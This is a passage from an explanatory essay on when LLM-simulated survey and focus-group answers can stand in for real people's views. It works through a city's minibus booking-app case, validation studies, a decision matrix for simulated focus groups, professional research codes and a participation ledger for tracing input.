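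*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (Yang, 2026) proposes making such a test a condition for using simulated estimates. A team first collects at least 500 pairs of human and simulated answers, with at least 50 for each version of the design or message under study. If the estimated bias is as large as the effect the team wants to detect, it abandons the simulation. Otherwise, it generates more simulated answers and runs an equivalence test against human ones. If the simulation fails, the team must reject the simulated estimate and report the failure.

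Yang's preprint, which is not peer-reviewed, does not show that a simulation can satisfy this strict rule. Its examples appear to be hypothetical, and at least one is inconsistent with Yang's own formula. In that example, a researcher compares two ways of framing a political issue, using 100 people and 123 simulated answers for each, with a margin of two points, and the simulation passes. But the formula gives a standard error of about 3.9 points for the comparison, so the simulation could not have passed even if the simulated and human results had been identical.

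Yang also excludes from the proposal interviews and other qualitative research, new situations with no equivalent in the training data, safety-critical decisions, and research into why people behave as they do. Much of the city's project therefore falls outside the proposal, whatever the test shows, because the city wants to know why riders would accept a new kind of booking.

### Taking statements back to riders

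The reasons in the spreadsheet need a different kind of check. Member checking means taking findings back to the people they describe and asking whether they are right. In ordinary interview research, those people supplied the material, so a rider can object, "That's not what I meant." No rider meant anything by a simulated reply. She can only judge whether it fits her, and "Does this sound right?" is too easy a question. A better procedure for the minibus might be:

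1. Ask the rider how she books now and what an app would change, and write down her answer before showing her anything.
2. Show her a few simulated statements and explain that a computer program wrote them and no rider said them.
3. Ask whether each one is true of her and, if so, when it last happened.
4. Let her reject it, reword it or say that it fits somebody else.
5. Ask what is missing.
6. Read back the notes and tell her how the city will use them.

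The request for a recent occasion does most of the work, as these invented responses show:

| Simulated statement | Rider's response | What the city can record |
|---|---|---|
| "I could finally book at night." | "Yes. I remembered my clinic at nine last Sunday and the line was shut." | One rider had this problem, in her own words |
| "My family can see where I am." | "Mum would love that. I wouldn't." | He rejects it; his mother may want it |
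| "The app would give me more independence." | "I suppose so." | Nothing yet, as the statement could mean almost anything |
| "Since my hip operation the app has been a lifesaver." | "What app?" | An invented experience, to delete |

If a rider confirms a simulated statement, the evidence is her account, and the statement only prompted it. Rewording and rejecting statements also gives riders some control over how the city describes them, which the researchers interviewed in *Simulacrum of Stories* found missing from simulated participants. But one rider's agreement does not show how many others would agree, so five riders confirming that they would like to book at night does not validate the 78% figure.

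### Comparing simulated and real interviews blind

Staff who wrote the personas may read real interviews looking for confirmation that the personas were right. Blind comparison reduces this risk by hiding which material came from people. The city could interview 12 riders, have the model play 12 personas answering the same questions, and put all the transcripts in the same format. Two people who have not seen any of the transcripts would then sort the answers into themes, without learning which were simulated until they had finished.

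Checking simulated feedback against real people's feedback is different from asking readers to guess which transcripts are real. Hullman and colleagues describe several studies that count it as support for a simulation when readers can't tell its text from human text. But readers can fail to tell them apart because the model writes naturally, even if all 12 simulated riders leave out the same objection.

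Comparing themes shows what the simulated interviews left out. Suppose the riders' interviews contain ten themes and the simulated ones eight, with three in both. The Jaccard index, a common measure of overlap, divides the number of shared themes by the number of different themes across both sets, which gives 3/(10 + 8 − 3) = 0.2. The city should also split the real interviews into two groups of six and compare those, because two small groups of riders will also raise different points. If their overlap is only 0.3, then 0.2 is better than it looks. But the score matters less than the seven themes that only riders raised, which may include dialysis.

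### A simulated focus group and 54 people

In *SAPIENT*, Ozpinar and Baygul Ozpinar (2026) checked simulated focus groups about corporate reputation against ratings from real people. Eight personas, including an activist, an investor, a journalist, a regulator and an employee, discussed three versions of a company's sustainability announcement, which emphasised targets, progress and accountability respectively. They ran each discussion 20 times with Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. They then recruited 54 people online, who read all three versions in random order and rated them from 1 to 7.

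| Version | Credibility, simulated | Credibility, people | Sentiment, simulated | Sentiment, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 3.81 | 4.20 | 3.96 | 5.41 |
| Progress | 3.85 | 4.61 | 4.08 | 5.20 |
| Accountability | 4.36 | 5.04 | 4.24 | 5.06 |

The simulation ranked the versions by credibility in the same order as people did. The main comparison, between accountability and targets, was statistically significant, and the researchers had registered that prediction in advance. This is fairly good evidence that the simulation picked up something real about the announcements. A company that used it only to find out which version people would find most believable would have chosen correctly.

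On sentiment, or how positively people felt, the simulated stakeholders ranked the three versions in the reverse of the human order. The human differences were too small to be significant, so people may have liked all three about equally. The simulated ratings were also 0.8 to 1.5 points too low. So simulated stakeholders are not always too positive, and a team that routinely lowered their ratings to correct for enthusiasm would have made this error worse.

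The agreement on credibility also has a weakness. In a separate test, the researchers reworded the accountability announcement without changing its facts, and the simulated credibility rating rose by 0.32 points. That is more than half the simulated gap between the best and worst versions, which was 0.55 points.

The researchers also compared themes in the open-ended answers. They measured overlaps of 0.07, 0.19 and 0.14 with a more lenient version of the Jaccard index, and counted this as a success because two of the three exceeded the 0.10 threshold they had set in advance. That threshold is low, since it allows most of the themes to appear in only the human or only the simulated answers. People's ratings also had two to five times the variance of the simulated ones.

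### When the checker is not a stakeholder

The 54 people in the *SAPIENT* study were members of the general public, and 85% of the 34 who gave their age were under 35. Ozpinar and Baygul Ozpinar defend using the general public on the ground that their system simulates general stakeholder reactions, not expert judgments. But most of the eight personas had specialised roles, and only one was an ordinary consumer, so the check cannot show whether the simulated regulator or activist resembled a real one.

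A second model can't settle this either. When the researchers repeated the accountability discussion with models from OpenAI and Google, all three models agreed closely on which personas would be most and least favourable, and the activist was always the least favourable. The researchers reasonably treat this as evidence that the pattern isn't peculiar to one model. But models trained on similar text could share a stereotype of activists, and only real activists could show whether it was wrong.

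In the minibus case, the easiest people to ask would be staff, carers and the dispatcher, who can each catch some errors. A carer can report that her son cannot read the screen, but not whether he wants his family to follow his journeys. The dispatcher knows about the dialysis patients because they ring her, but she may know nothing about riders who stopped using the bus because the phone line was so difficult, and who might welcome an app. If the city records only that "people with experience of the service" checked the replies, nobody can tell later which of these gaps remain.

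### When the simulated answer changes the human one

A person who reads a simulated answer before giving her own may move towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A rider who hears that most simulated passengers wanted to book at night might agree out of politeness or because she depends on the city for her transport. She might also find the suggestion sensible.

*Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* describes a study in which 12 people in the UK helped to build simulations of themselves, called agents, to answer questions about home energy. One question was about a social tariff, a cheaper rate for households that struggle with their bills. One participant wanted to tie the discount to using power at certain times, partly so that people would not sit and watch television all day. The participant's agent instead pointed out that such households can find it hard to change when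 they use power. After reflecting on this, the participant concluded that the agent had captured "everything that I would want".

That is not evidence that the agent had predicted the participant's view, although a good argument may have genuinely changed the participant's mind. If the city shows riders the simulated replies first, it learns what they think after reading them, which may differ from what they would have told a neighbour.

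Asking riders before showing them the simulated replies, as in the procedure above, avoids most of the anchoring. The city could also measure it by showing the replies to half of the riders before they answer and to the other half afterwards. But with 50 riders in each half, the standard error of the difference would be about ten percentage points, so the city would detect only strong anchoring.

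### When people trust an agent they helped to build

Riders who build their own digital twins could also check them, since they may be the best judges of whether a twin is right. The same energy study tested this idea. Participants completed a survey about their values, personality and home, and GPT-5 used their answers to write a description of each person. In an interview of about an hour, participants corrected the description and compared their answers to three scenarios with their agent's. If the answers differed substantially, the researcher added the participant's comments to the description and ran the agent again. Later, the participants and their agents separately answered a survey with new scenarios.

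Ten of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, but the individual answers did not justify that much confidence. Some agents matched the direction of every answer their person gave, while others matched almost none. The agents gave strong opinions more often than people did and never chose the neutral option, which people sometimes chose. One proposal was to slow electric car charging when little renewable power was available. Whenever an agent and its person disagreed about direction on this proposal, the agent was in favour and the person was against.

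The agents also missed practical objections. People worried that they might need the car urgently, while the agents focused on benefits to the electricity grid. Another participant opposed a proposal because "a sick child may not be able to get warm" if it had no fail-safe. That participant's agent supported the proposal but asked for "strong transparency and safeguards". The two concerns are related, but only the participant's would lead a designer to consider a sick child who needs heating. An agent simulating a dialysis patient could similarly ask for "flexible booking" without mentioning the ward.

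The paper argues that taking part can work as an "overtrust engine". Participants had mostly seen their agents improve until the answers matched their own, and they gave their ratings without seeing the later survey results. They may have valued the agents more because they had helped make them. People also tend to accept general statements as descriptions of themselves (the Barnum effect), and phrases such as "I value choice and transparency" fit almost anyone.

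With 12 participants and no comparison group, the study cannot show that building the agents caused the overconfidence. Some of the disagreement may also reflect unsettled opinions, because most participants had thought little about these energy questions before. Even so, the city should not rely only on a rider's approval of her twin. It should also test the twin on new questions that she answers without seeing the twin's replies.

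Correcting an agent can also make its other answers worse. One participant opposed a social tariff, so the researcher updated the agent to match. When a related proposal came up in the later survey, the updated agent opposed it, but the participant was neutral. The participant could not have noticed this problem during the interview.

### Finding objections that nobody simulated

Even careful member checking can miss an objection if it covers only the statements on the list, so the city also needs some interviews that do not start from the simulation. A small number may not be enough if the city chooses riders at random. If none of *n* riders raises an objection, the share of all riders who would raise it could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. For example, after 12 interviews without a mention of dialysis, more than a fifth of riders could still have the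 problem.

The city can improve its chances by interviewing a varied group of riders, including people who travel to hospital, to work and to see friends, people who cancel often, and people who have stopped travelling. It could also ask the dispatcher which calls an app could not handle. The city cannot use interviews chosen this way to estimate how common a problem is, but a single one may show that a return time is impossible to predict.

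A similar problem arises when a team uses simulation to decide what to test. Suppose the city simulates reactions to ten booking systems and shows riders only the two most popular. Riders can reject both, but they never see the other eight, so the city cannot learn whether the simulation discarded the best one. Hullman and colleagues describe a study in which simulations correctly predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects and failed on two of the smaller ones. When several designs are close in popularity, the simulation may therefore discard good ones more or less by chance. Adding one or two randomly chosen discarded designs to the human test would give the city some idea of how often this happens.

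### When checking costs more than asking

Checking can be cheap. *SAPIENT* paid its 54 participants £2.50 each, or £135 in total, but they had signed up to an online research service. Minibus riders may need large print, an interpreter, a home visit or a lift to the meeting, and the city has far fewer of them to ask.

The checking can also fall on people who gain little from it. Suppose the city asks 100 riders to check ten simulated replies each, at two minutes a reply. That takes more than 33 hours in total, much of it spent correcting a machine's mistakes about disabled people's lives. A ten-minute conversation with each rider would take about 17 hours and would let the riders choose the subject. The city can pay them for either, but payment doesn't make checking replies a better use of their time. If a software company then uses the corrections to improve its product, the riders have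 also done some of the company's development work.

Asking people first would have answered the city's original question better and for less money. The city had to ask 100 riders anyway to find out that the simulation was 20 points too high, and their answers alone gave it an estimate of 55%. If 6% of riders are on dialysis and would mention the uncertain return time when asked an open question, about six of those 100 riders would have brought it up.

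## Rules for what provisional input may decide

A city that has 1,000 simulated replies but has not yet spoken to any riders can still use the replies, for example to choose which topics to raise first in an interview. It needs a rule that limits such uses. People who never saw the spreadsheet also need to know the rule, because writers tend to drop the word "simulated" when they carry a finding from one document to the next.

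### A decision matrix for simulated focus groups

*Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a rule for political parties, which use focus groups to learn how voters think and to try out messages. In a focus group, typically six to ten people discuss a topic while a researcher observes. A party can use the paper's decision matrix to judge when a simulated group may be enough and when it needs real people, based on the purpose of the group, the risk of the decision and the empirical basis of the tool.

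Whether a party should use simulation depends first on its purpose. Novelli and colleagues rule it out, however low the risk, when the party wants to see how people arrive at their political views and defend them in conversation, because models tend to agree too readily, slip out of their assigned characters and leave out minority views. When the party wants to compare options it has already drafted, they think simulation can help it discard weak versions of a message, test how reactions might change after an event such as a scandal, and find out which assumptions affect the results most.

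Risk means the damage if the simulation is wrong. At the lowest level, the results only help the team to learn. At the middle level, they affect real choices with limited reach that the party can reverse fairly easily, such as event scheduling. At the highest level, an error can spread widely and cost a lot, as with paid advertising. Novelli, interviewed by Karpas (2026) in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, gave the decision to enter an alliance as another high-risk example.

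For the empirical basis, the matrix has five levels:

- G0: personas that exist only in a prompt
- G1: simulated participants based on data about real people, including digital twins
- G2: a G0 or G1 simulation that people have quickly corrected
- G3: a session of real people with some simulated participants, an AI moderator or both
- G4: an entirely human group, with AI only as an assistant

The matrix then sets a minimum level for each combination of purpose and risk:

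| Purpose | Low risk | Middle risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing drafted options | G0–G1 | G1–G2 | G2, plus human groups or experiments before acting |
| Understanding how people form their views | G4 | G4 | G4 |

The middle column is ambiguous. The table seems to allow G1, but the paper's example is stricter. In it, an invented campaign uses G1 simulations to narrow down three messages. Once the results will determine which messages get more money, the paper calls G1 "no longer sufficient", and the campaign holds three live groups. A hurried team would prefer the looser reading, but the stricter one is safer, given that Pew's digital twins were wrong by 12 points on average despite their long profiles.

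A bigger weakness is that the matrix grades a tool by what went into it rather than by its proven accuracy. More data about people does not guarantee better answers. In the preference tests, leaving out the description of the audience made almost no difference. A team could therefore move from G0 to G1 by buying a more expensive tool, and gain permission for riskier uses without evidence that the new tool's answers are closer to people's. It would be better to also require a comparison with people's answers to a similar question.

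The matrix is a proposal, and the paper does not report that any party has used it.

### Rewording a questionnaire

Suppose the city wants to improve a questionnaire about booking before sending it to riders. Staff draft three versions of each question and try them on the simulated riders. They are comparing drafted options, and the risk is low if a few real riders will test the questionnaire before it goes to everyone. Under the matrix, staff can therefore use even the city's invented personas, which are at G0. If the questionnaire were going straight to every rider, the risk would be at the middle level, and people would probably have to correct the simulation first.

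The simulation might show that someone who answers "My daughter books for me" then has to say how long she waits on hold. It is less likely to show which words confuse people, so the riders' test is needed for that.

Staff could also apply this permission too broadly. If the simulated riders seem uninterested in a question about keeping the phone line, someone may suggest cutting the question to save space. Real riders then couldn't give the answer the city most needs. A sensible local rule would let staff use simulation to add or reword questions, but not to remove them.

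### Ending phone booking

Staff might present ending phone booking as a choice between two drafted options, app or phone. The risk is high, because a dialysis patient who cannot arrange a trip home could be stranded at the hospital, and the dispatcher may have found another job by the time the city reverses its decision. Under the matrix, the city would need a simulation that people have corrected, and then human groups or experiments, before it acts.

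But the city does not yet know why riders call. It needs to understand how they use the phone line, and the matrix requires a human group from the start for that purpose. Either way, the city needs evidence from people before it closes the line, but starting with a human group involves riders while the plan can still change.

The city could also avoid the high-risk column by dividing the decision into small steps. It might shorten the phone hours in spring, remove the number from its leaflets in summer and close the line in autumn because hardly anyone rings. Each step looks limited and reversible, so staff should rate the risk of the whole plan before they take the first one.

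Even a city that followed the matrix perfectly might not give riders a say. It could switch off the phone line in one district for a month and count the missed appointments. This would produce good evidence, but the riders would be subjects of an experiment, not participants in the decision. A rule about evidence may be enough for a party, which is entitled to choose its own slogans, but a city that owes its riders a say also needs a rule about who decides.

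Novelli and colleagues also want to ban some uses no matter how well the simulation works, such as refining disinformation or messages meant to discourage people from voting. They acknowledge that the same matrix leads to such uses when a party has a different objective. The city could face a milder version of this problem if it used simulated riders to find the closure announcement that would draw the fewest complaints. Under the matrix, this would count as a comparison of messages, even though the city's purpose would be to keep riders from complaining.

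### What professional codes require

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) has detailed rules on simulated answers. Under AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), which its members amended in June, only human beings count as participants or respondents. Members should not use words such as "poll" or "survey" for data created through AI. When they release results that include simulated answers, they must disclose, among other things:

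- that AI generated some or all of the answers, and how
- the number of human responses
- whether and how researchers checked the AI's output
- the limitations of the study, including those of the AI tools

AAPOR's *Summary of changes for membership vote* (2026) lists a new duty to explain how researchers created artificial samples. The disclosure duties apply to results delivered to a client as well as published ones, so they would cover a report that a research firm gave privately to the city. Part of the disclosure for the minibus might read: "A language model generated all the answers from personas that city staff wrote. Human responses: 0. Nobody has compared the answers with riders' views." A committee would probably treat the 78% more carefully if the number of human responses appeared beside it.

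The number of simulated answers need not appear. In the AAPOR task force report *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) advise against giving it because the outputs are not independent and the number depends on how the software was set up. The city would therefore remove "1,000 simulated residents" from the headline.

These duties do not forbid weak evidence. A researcher could apparently meet the duty on checking by disclosing that nobody had checked the answers. Other parts of the Code are stricter. Members promise not to claim more confidence than their methods justify, and to correct distortions of their data even when a client is responsible. If an AAPOR member had supplied the 78% figure and the city presented it as the views of disabled residents, the member would have to try to correct the claim with everyone who had received it. This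 duty is unusual because it still applies after the researcher has handed over the figure.

ESOMAR, a worldwide association for market research and related work, shares a code with the International Chamber of Commerce. The latest version, ICC/ESOMAR (2025), is mandatory for ESOMAR's members and members of other associations that adopt it. India's market research society set April 2026 as its starting date for the code, according to Marketing Mind. Researchers must tell people at the start if a synthetic persona is collecting data from them. Clients must make sure their contractors know and follow the code. Research World's *Why The ICC/Esomar Code Will Matter More Than Ever In 2026* summarises two further duties: to disclose the role of AI and the extent of human oversight, and to tell the public when published findings rely on synthetic data or AI.

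Members of Britain's Market Research Society (MRS) must follow its code, but the society's *Guidance on Using AI and Related Technologies* (2023) uses "should" for practices it only recommends. The MRS *Code of Conduct 2023* lists four sets of guidelines that also bind members, including one on data protection and one on prize draws, but none is specifically about AI. As of 2023, members therefore had to apply the general rules to work with AI but could depart from the AI guidance's own recommendations.

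Consent matters when a team tries to improve a tool's empirical basis. The Insights Association, an American trade body, requires its members to obtain informed consent for using people's data. According to its *Code in Action*, using that data to build simulated respondents may be a material change from the purpose people agreed to. If the city wanted to base its personas on last year's rider interviews, it might first have to ask those riders for new consent, and it could ask them about the phone line in the same call.

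These codes come from professional associations and are not government rules for public consultations. The ICC/ESOMAR code is written to cover everyone involved in research, but an association has little power over a city whose own staff write the prompts. The city can make the rules easier to enforce by putting them in its contracts and applying the same terms to its own departments.

### What civic and polling experts advise

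Partnership on AI's *Emerging Technology for Public Engagement*, which is non-binding, suggests using synthetic participants to find obvious faults in a draft questionnaire or activity, to give a rough overview of a community, and to let inexperienced staff practise. It warns that synthetic participants capture only snapshots of behaviour, whereas a main purpose of public engagement is to discover experiences that nobody has documented. The dialysis patients' arrangement with the dispatcher is one such experience.

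Partnership on AI also recommends asking whether a tool gives people more or less power over decisions. In the minibus example, this question distinguishes the two cases better than accuracy does. Clearer questions could help riders express what they want, while treating simulated responses as a mandate to close the phone line would take the decision away from them.

Rothschild and colleagues likewise treat pretesting as a less serious use than filling gaps in human data, and they consider replacing respondents entirely to be particularly risky. They suspect that simulated answers are often less accurate for populations that are expensive to reach. If so, the city would save the most money on the riders whom the model represents worst. They give no figures for this, and their report presents their own views, not necessarily those of AAPOR's council.

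### A label that travels with each claim

A disclosure at the front of a report does not help someone who sees only a sentence copied from it. The city could therefore keep a record for each claim, with a number that accompanies the claim into every later document. Some entries might look like this:

| Claim | Status | Origin | Who checked it, and the result | Decision it touched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
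| 1. 78% would accept booking by app | Contradicted | Model A, prompt 3, 4 May | Research officer: 55% of 100 random riders | App requirement, now reopened |
| 2. "I could finally book at night" | Checked | Model A, prompt 3, 4 May | Interviewer: one rider described a recent case | Question about evening booking |
| 3. "Small buttons would be hard for me" | Simulated | Model A, prompt 3, 4 May | Nobody | Choice of screens to test |
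| 4. "I ring from the ward when they unhook me" | Said by a rider | Rider 7, interview, 9 June | Interviewer: read back to rider 7 | Future of the phone line |

The origin needs to include the full prompt and the exact model version, since the same question can produce a different figure after an update. "Checked" also means little without the result beside it. For claim 2, that result is one rider's statement.

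When the human answers contradict the 78%, staff can use the last column to find and reopen every requirement that relied on it. They should also keep the contradicted claim in the record, because a colleague may otherwise generate it again next year and think it is new.

The safest rule for summaries is to give each one the weakest status of any claim in it. If staff combine claims 2, 3 and 4 into "Riders want evening booking, large buttons and a way to call from hospital", the summary would be "simulated" until someone checks the claim about buttons, which still rests on a simulation. Staff who want a stronger label can remove that claim.

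A reply needs an entry in the record only when somebody wants to use it outside the original spreadsheet, so labelling all 1,000 replies would waste time. A label cannot guarantee that people will be cautious, as the experiment with unanswerable questions showed. The record works better if the software for contracts or committee papers rejects any requirement whose only source has the status "simulated".

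### The Participation Ledger

A record of this kind can stop a simulated claim from passing as a rider's view, but it may not show whether the riders' own input changed anything. Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, proposes a Participation Ledger to trace that influence. Mushkani designed it for AI systems in public services, such as tools for urban planning. For the minibus app, it could work like this:

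1. Contribution: rider 7 explains that she cannot give a return time. The entry records her role, how the city recruited her, what she agreed to and what the city paid her.
2. Change: the supplier adds an "open return" option, and the entry for this change must cite her contribution.
3. Test: a tester books a trip without a return time and checks that the passenger can call for the bus later.
4. Evaluation run: the supplier repeats the test on each new version and records the result.
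5. Capability Voucher: if an update breaks the option, an authorised community representative can ask the city to pause the update.
6. Participation Credit: if the test catches the fault, the ledger credits the rider or her organisation, and the city can turn the credit into payment under terms agreed beforehand.

The repeated test is the most useful part of this design. Consultation reports usually record a concern once, but an app may change every month. A repeated test keeps checking for the concern after the staff who heard it have left. The voucher has limited force because it works only inside an organisation that has agreed to follow it, through its contracts or its control over software releases.

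Mushkani's examples of contributors are residents, community stewards, facilitators and researchers, so the city would have to add its own mark for simulated input. Otherwise an invented objection could enter the ledger as a contribution, and its recorded history would make it look real. The ledger already requires people who speak for others to state their role, so that readers do not mistake them for the affected group. The same principle should apply to a model.

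The ledger has had only a minimal technical check, in which Mushkani confirmed that software could validate sample entries. The paper reports no long-term use in a public service. Mushkani drew the ledger's requirements from the paper's four urban AI projects but did not test it in them. The projects' public documents show why such a record might help. All four gave only partial details about consent, three did not specify payment, and none fully linked people's contributions to particular changes, though the projects may have done more than they documented.

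A process could still be bad even if its ledger is complete. Mushkani warns that organisations might concentrate on filling in the fields instead of sharing power. Keeping a permanent record also conflicts with letting people withdraw. Rider 7's entry contains information about her health, and on a small service her neighbours might recognise her from it. Mushkani suggests using pseudonyms and storing references instead of the original content, which reduces the risk but does not remove it.

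### Deadlines and the power to block

Novelli and colleagues expect that teams running late will be tempted to ignore these rules, because a simulation takes hours and human focus groups take weeks to organise. They argue that strategists will choose the faster method without any bad faith. They also warn that over several campaigns a party could lose the skill of interpreting real conversations, such as telling polite agreement from enthusiasm. They base this warning on older research about automation and have not measured the effect in parties.

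Besides deadline pressure, Novelli and colleagues describe "results shopping", in which someone commissions simulations until one gives the preferred answer. The city's record should therefore include every run. If six prompts produced acceptance rates from 52% to 78% and the committee received only the highest, a reader could then see this from the record.

Rules like these probably work only if somebody can stop a decision. The matrix's safeguards include separate people to commission and interpret a simulation, an internal group that can request new simulations or human focus groups, and outside audits when the stakes are high. But a manager can refuse the group's requests. The city could strengthen the rule by requiring a signature from someone who does not share the project's deadline before it closes the phone line.

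The choice of signatory affects how much power riders have. A contracts officer could confirm that staff had asked riders and recorded their answers, a form of quality control. A panel of riders could read those answers and reject the closure, which would place the process much higher on Arnstein's ladder. However, a panel of people who like the phone line could also delay an app that would help those who can never get through. It would be fairer to let the panel block the closure of the phone line but not the launch of the app.

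This arrangement also makes a missed deadline less harmful. If the city has not finished asking riders, the app can start while the phone line stays open. The delay costs the city money, but nobody loses a way to book. Not counting the time to arrange them, the 100 ten-minute conversations described earlier would take two staff members little more than a working day each, so the deadline may be a weaker excuse here than in an election campaign.

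Outside organizations can refuse simulated evidence too. *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) explains the policy of FiftyPlusOne, which combines polls to estimate public opinion but excludes AI-generated ones. It cites a "poll" that the Public Sentiment Institute released in March. An aggregator can exclude such polls fairly easily because it does not depend on any single one, but refusing simulated evidence is harder for a project manager whose only figure is the 78%.

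There is little evidence here on whether people follow such rules. The March "poll" appeared before AAPOR changed its Code, so it can't be used to judge compliance with the new wording. Axios corrected its story about maternal health, but only after publication. AAPOR's Code provides for formal investigations of alleged violations, in which members must supply enough detail for another researcher to evaluate the study. The Code itself lists no penalties.

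The city can at least test its own compliance. For future trials of the ledger, Mushkani proposes measuring whether an independent reviewer can trace a change to its origin within a limited time. The city could give an outsider an hour to find out which residents wanted the requirement "Residents will book by app". If the outsider can trace it only to a prompt that the staff wrote, the city should treat the requirement as a guess again.
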